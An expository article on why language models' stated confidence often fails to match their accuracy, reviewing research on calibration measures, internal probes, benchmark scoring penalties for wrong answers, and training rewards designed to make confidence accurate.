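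## Why stated confidence comes apart from correctness

A model generates a stated confidence such as "95%" the same way it generates an answer, one token at a time, from all the preceding text, including its own reasoning. If a model misread the tank problem and then checked its answer of 60 litres three times, it would generate its confidence figure from text containing three confirmations of that answer. It has no separate record of how often it has been right about such problems, so the figure will match its accuracy only if training has calibrated it.

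A model's stated confidence in contradictory answers to the same question can add up to more than 100%, even though only one answer can be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found this on questions unlike the training data, even for a model that they had trained to state its confidence accurately. They sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence that the model gave to each different answer. A model could, for example, put 80% on 60 litres in one run and 80% on 67.5 litres in the next, because it states each confidence level after arguing for a different answer.

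### A stock argument for checkmate

An argument can also sound specific while owing little to the problem. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to imitate written explanations of 12,002 chess positions. On 100 test positions, none of them checkmate, the model declared checkmate 28 times. A later version, which did part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, did so 19 times. On two unrelated boards it wrote that material was "irrelevant" and that a rook "delivers a perpetual check", changing little except the rook's square. (Perpetual check is a way to draw a game, so the phrase doesn't even support the claim.)

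Kshirsagar compared the wording of 96 such explanations and found an average similarity of 0.68 between boards, against 0.27 for explanations of ordinary moves. He concludes that the model was filling in a memorised template. The examples support this, but the comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 96 explanations have the same conclusion, while the ordinary ones are for different moves, so the 96 would be more alike even without a template. Explanations of real checkmates would be a fairer comparison, but the test contained none.

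Reinforcement learning that gave false checkmate claims the lowest possible reward reduced them to 0 in 100 positions, and to 5 in a larger test of 1,000. Because the test included no real checkmates, the result doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise checkmate or just stopped declaring it. The model never stated a probability, so the study is evidence about fluent justification but doesn't measure calibration. A reader, or the model itself, could still take a fluent justification as a reason for high confidence.

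### Stated confidence against agreement

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of confidence on the same long answers. Its benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models to questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Asked for a probability after each answer, the models gave only a handful of figures, mostly high. In ordinary chat models, these figures had no visible relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss. The True/False method also failed, because many models put nearly all the probability on one of the two words. Only agreement among ten responses to the same question was well calibrated.

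This test is probably easier for agreement than ordinary use would be, because the researchers asked about each multiple-choice option separately, so many of the judgements they scored were rejections of wrong options. They also had only 250 questions per set. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* found stated confidence and agreement about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is a different test from calibration.

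The calibration of token probabilities varied by developer. The reasoning of gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early, and the models then gave that option almost all the probability. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their token probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of the models they were built on, or better. This fits what Yoon and colleagues found, that removing the alternatives from a chain of thought harms calibration. But the developers' training methods differ in many undisclosed ways, and Müller and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that covering several options explains the better calibration.

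Confidence scores that are all the same are harder to correct than scores that are too high but still vary. If a model states 90% when it is right 70% of the time and 70% when it is right 50% of the time, subtracting 20 points fixes both. If it states 99% on everything, a correction can lower the average but can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### What a model's internal signals contain

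A model's internal activity might contain information about correctness that its stated confidence lacks. Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B after training it with rewards for right answers only. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% correctly. They then measured its confidence in four ways:

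| Source of the confidence figure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| A probe reading its last layer | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| A second 7B model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The first row shows the scores a model would get by stating 100% on every answer. The probe scores far better, mostly because its average confidence is closer to the model's accuracy. Someone who knew only that the model was right 63% of the time could state 63% on every answer and get an expected calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the probe's. The answer's token probabilities were much too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than anything else in the table. So the model's output contained useful information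 about correctness that its stated confidence left out.

No internal signal was best in every setting. On mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.65, while the answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52. On six other question sets, the probe trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Goodfire's probes could detect a model's answer before the model stated it, but detecting which answer a model favours is much easier than detecting whether that answer is right.

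### When checks share an error

Checks can justify high confidence, but only if a wrong answer is likely to fail them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, and a check agrees with its answer 90% of the time if the answer is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the checks are independent, three agreements give odds of

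$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3 = 40.5$$

to 1, which is a probability of about 98%.

Now suppose the checks start from the same misreading as the answer, as in the tank problem, and agree 90% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the chance of being right is still 60% after three agreements, or after any number of them.

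Real checks probably fall between these cases. The last column of this table assumes that the checks share the error for half of the wrong answers and are independent for the other half:

| Agreements in a row | Independent checks | Checks that always share the error | Checks that share it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% | 74% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 60% | 75% |

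In the last column, the probability can't rise above 75% however many checks agree, because agreement can't rule out the shared errors. A model that treated these checks as independent would give 98% confidence after three agreed, when only 74% is justified. More thinking would then widen the gap between stated confidence and the chance of being right, even if every step of each check were sound.

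The same arithmetic applies to agreement between separate runs, although Müller and colleagues found no sign that shared errors were common on their questions. When Damani and colleagues had a model assess the same answer several times, its confidence figures varied little, and averaging them improved calibration only modestly. Running a program or rereading the original question is a more informative check, because a wrong answer is more likely to fail it.

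### Why training rewards guessing

A model's errors and its overconfidence arise at different stages of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many factual errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The paper's mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

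Such a model can still be well calibrated, because predicting text well requires assigning realistic probabilities. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Those figures measure the calibration of token probabilities, not stated confidence.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing gets an average reward of $q$ and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, whether it is 51% or 100%.

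This fits the results for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right, and it then behaved as if it stated 100% confidence on every question. *CALIBER* reports nearly the same pattern in 7- and 30-billion-parameter models from the AI company Cohere. On mathematics problems, the smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.64 before this training to 0.50 after.

The effects of ordinary reinforcement learning on calibration were mixed in Damani and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it harms calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six unfamiliar question sets. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

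### Benchmarks and the penalty for errors

Most benchmarks use the same scoring as the training reward. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

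The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the cost of an error in the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. Answering then earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The original paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.)

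*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature* in 2026, tests the proposal on four models. The researchers ran each model on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the safeguard |
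|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard raises every model's score when the scoring includes a stated penalty, but lowers it under ordinary scoring, so a company competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out.

The four models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a mistake grew. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models were overconfident even when they were told the penalty, and changing how benchmarks are scored won't fix that unless it also changes how developers train models.

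The study shows that different scoring would favour different systems, but it doesn't test whether developers would then build more cautious ones. That is plausible, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions while most benchmarks rewarded guessing, so developers can train for caution without waiting for benchmarks to change. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves no room for a hedged answer.

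Some direct evidence comes from studies that changed the rewards used in training. *CALIBER* and Damani and colleagues changed the reward for confidence, while *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this answer substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too large, training gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions.

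### Willingness to guess

One way to measure how readily a model guesses is to take the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly rather than declined to answer. In OpenAI's SimpleQA example, this guessing rate was 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The rate measures how willing a model is to answer, not the probability it states. A wrong answer counts equally as a guess whether the model says it is only 10% sure or claims to be certain.

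A low rate also doesn't guarantee few errors, because the rate excludes the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest is wrong on 6% of all questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on only 20% of the rest is wrong on 12%.

A model's willingness to guess can change without any change in its knowledge. In the *Nature* paper's SimpleQA tests, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong under ordinary instructions. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and that it should always answer, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. o4-mini got about 20% right under both instructions, so GPT-5-mini looked less knowledgeable under ordinary instructions but scored slightly higher once both models were guessing.

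### A reward for accurate confidence

Training can also score the confidence figure itself. Damani and colleagues use the reward

$$R = y - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence. The first term is the ordinary reward for being right and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer earns $1 - (1-p)^2$, which simplifies to $2p - p^2$, and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

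$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $p = q$ and negative otherwise, so the model's average reward is highest, at $q^2$, when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. The ordinary reward would average 0.60 in all three cases. Because $q^2$ rises with $q$, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

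The formula has to keep the reward for correctness, because with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other confidence penalties are so severe that this strategy scores better than an honest attempt even with the correctness reward. Under the logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with an honest 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% scores 0.

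This reward doesn't train a model to decline to answer. "I don't know" with 0% confidence earns 0, and an attempt with accurately stated confidence $q$ earns $q^2$, which is never less. The model will probably still guess but give its guesses low confidence, and a user or software then has to decide which answers are too uncertain to use.

The formula also can't provide information the model lacks. If the model has no way to distinguish a misread problem from a correctly read one, the best it can do is state its average accuracy on problems of that kind.

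In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the new reward reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

They also tested how much of the gain came from reasoning about uncertainty. The model trained with the new reward normally writes a short analysis of its own confidence before giving the figure. These are the results on HotpotQA with and without that analysis:

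| Training reward | Analysis of confidence | Average tokens | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 92 | 0.37 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 224 | 0.34 |
| Right answers and confidence | No | 113 | 0.09 |
| Right answers and confidence | Yes | 249 | 0.03 |

When the ordinary model was asked to think about its uncertainty, its responses more than doubled in length but its calibration hardly improved. Changing the reward made a large difference to calibration even without the extra thinking. These responses are very short by the standards of reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward would affect a chain of 30,000 tokens.

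The gains were also smaller on unfamiliar questions. Average ECE over the six other sets fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. A variant first trained on examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated outside mathematics but less accurate there, at 43.8% compared with 52.5% for the ordinary model.

*CALIBER* tested the same reward on Cohere's models. The reward again improved calibration, but the 30-billion-parameter model got 42.8% of graduate-level science questions right, compared with 59.9% after ordinary training. The proof shows that a model earns the highest reward by being both accurate and well calibrated. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model, or that a model trained on mathematics will stay accurate in other subjects.

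### Different targets before and after thinking

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence before thinking and again after answering. It scores each figure against a different target, one that matches what can be judged at that point. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first figure is 62.5% in all eight. The target for the second figure is 100% in the five successful attempts and 0% in the other three.

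The reward depends on the squared difference between each figure and its target, and it also includes rewards for a right answer and the correct format. The first figure's target is the same for every attempt at a problem, while the other rewards vary a lot between attempts. That variation outweighed the training signal for the first figure, so the model soon used only a few values for it. The researchers fixed this by first training that figure alone, for 400 of the 500 steps on the smaller model and 100 on the larger one.

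They trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested the second figure on similar problems and three unfamiliar sets of questions. The table gives the ECE:

| Questions | Model size | Right answers only | Damani and colleagues' reward | *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science) | 7B | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
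| GPQA (science) | 30B | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

*CALIBER* has the lowest ECE in every row, and its accuracy on mathematics was less than 2 points below that of ordinary training. Its ECE advantage on mathematics is clear for the smaller model but negligible for the larger one, where Damani and colleagues' reward gave a slightly better AUROC (0.807 against 0.797). The researchers chose which version of each model to report based on its results on the same mathematics test, so those figures are somewhat flattering.

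The SimpleQA results show that the method is far from solving the problem. Both models got about 5% of the questions right, and the smaller one had an ECE of 0.296. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 35%. On GPQA, its confidence was fairly accurate on average, but its AUROC was only 0.585, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

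The researchers swapped the targets to test whether it matters how they are matched. This raised ECE on the unfamiliar questions in all six comparisons. On mathematics, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the targets swapped, with an ECE of 0.024. The comparison for the larger model is harder to interpret because the paper describes 400 steps of preliminary training for the swapped version and only 100 for the original.

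The difference between the two figures also directly measures what thinking adds. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes are in the right direction but small, so working through a question only slightly improved the model's judgment of whether its answer was correct, even with a reward designed for this purpose.
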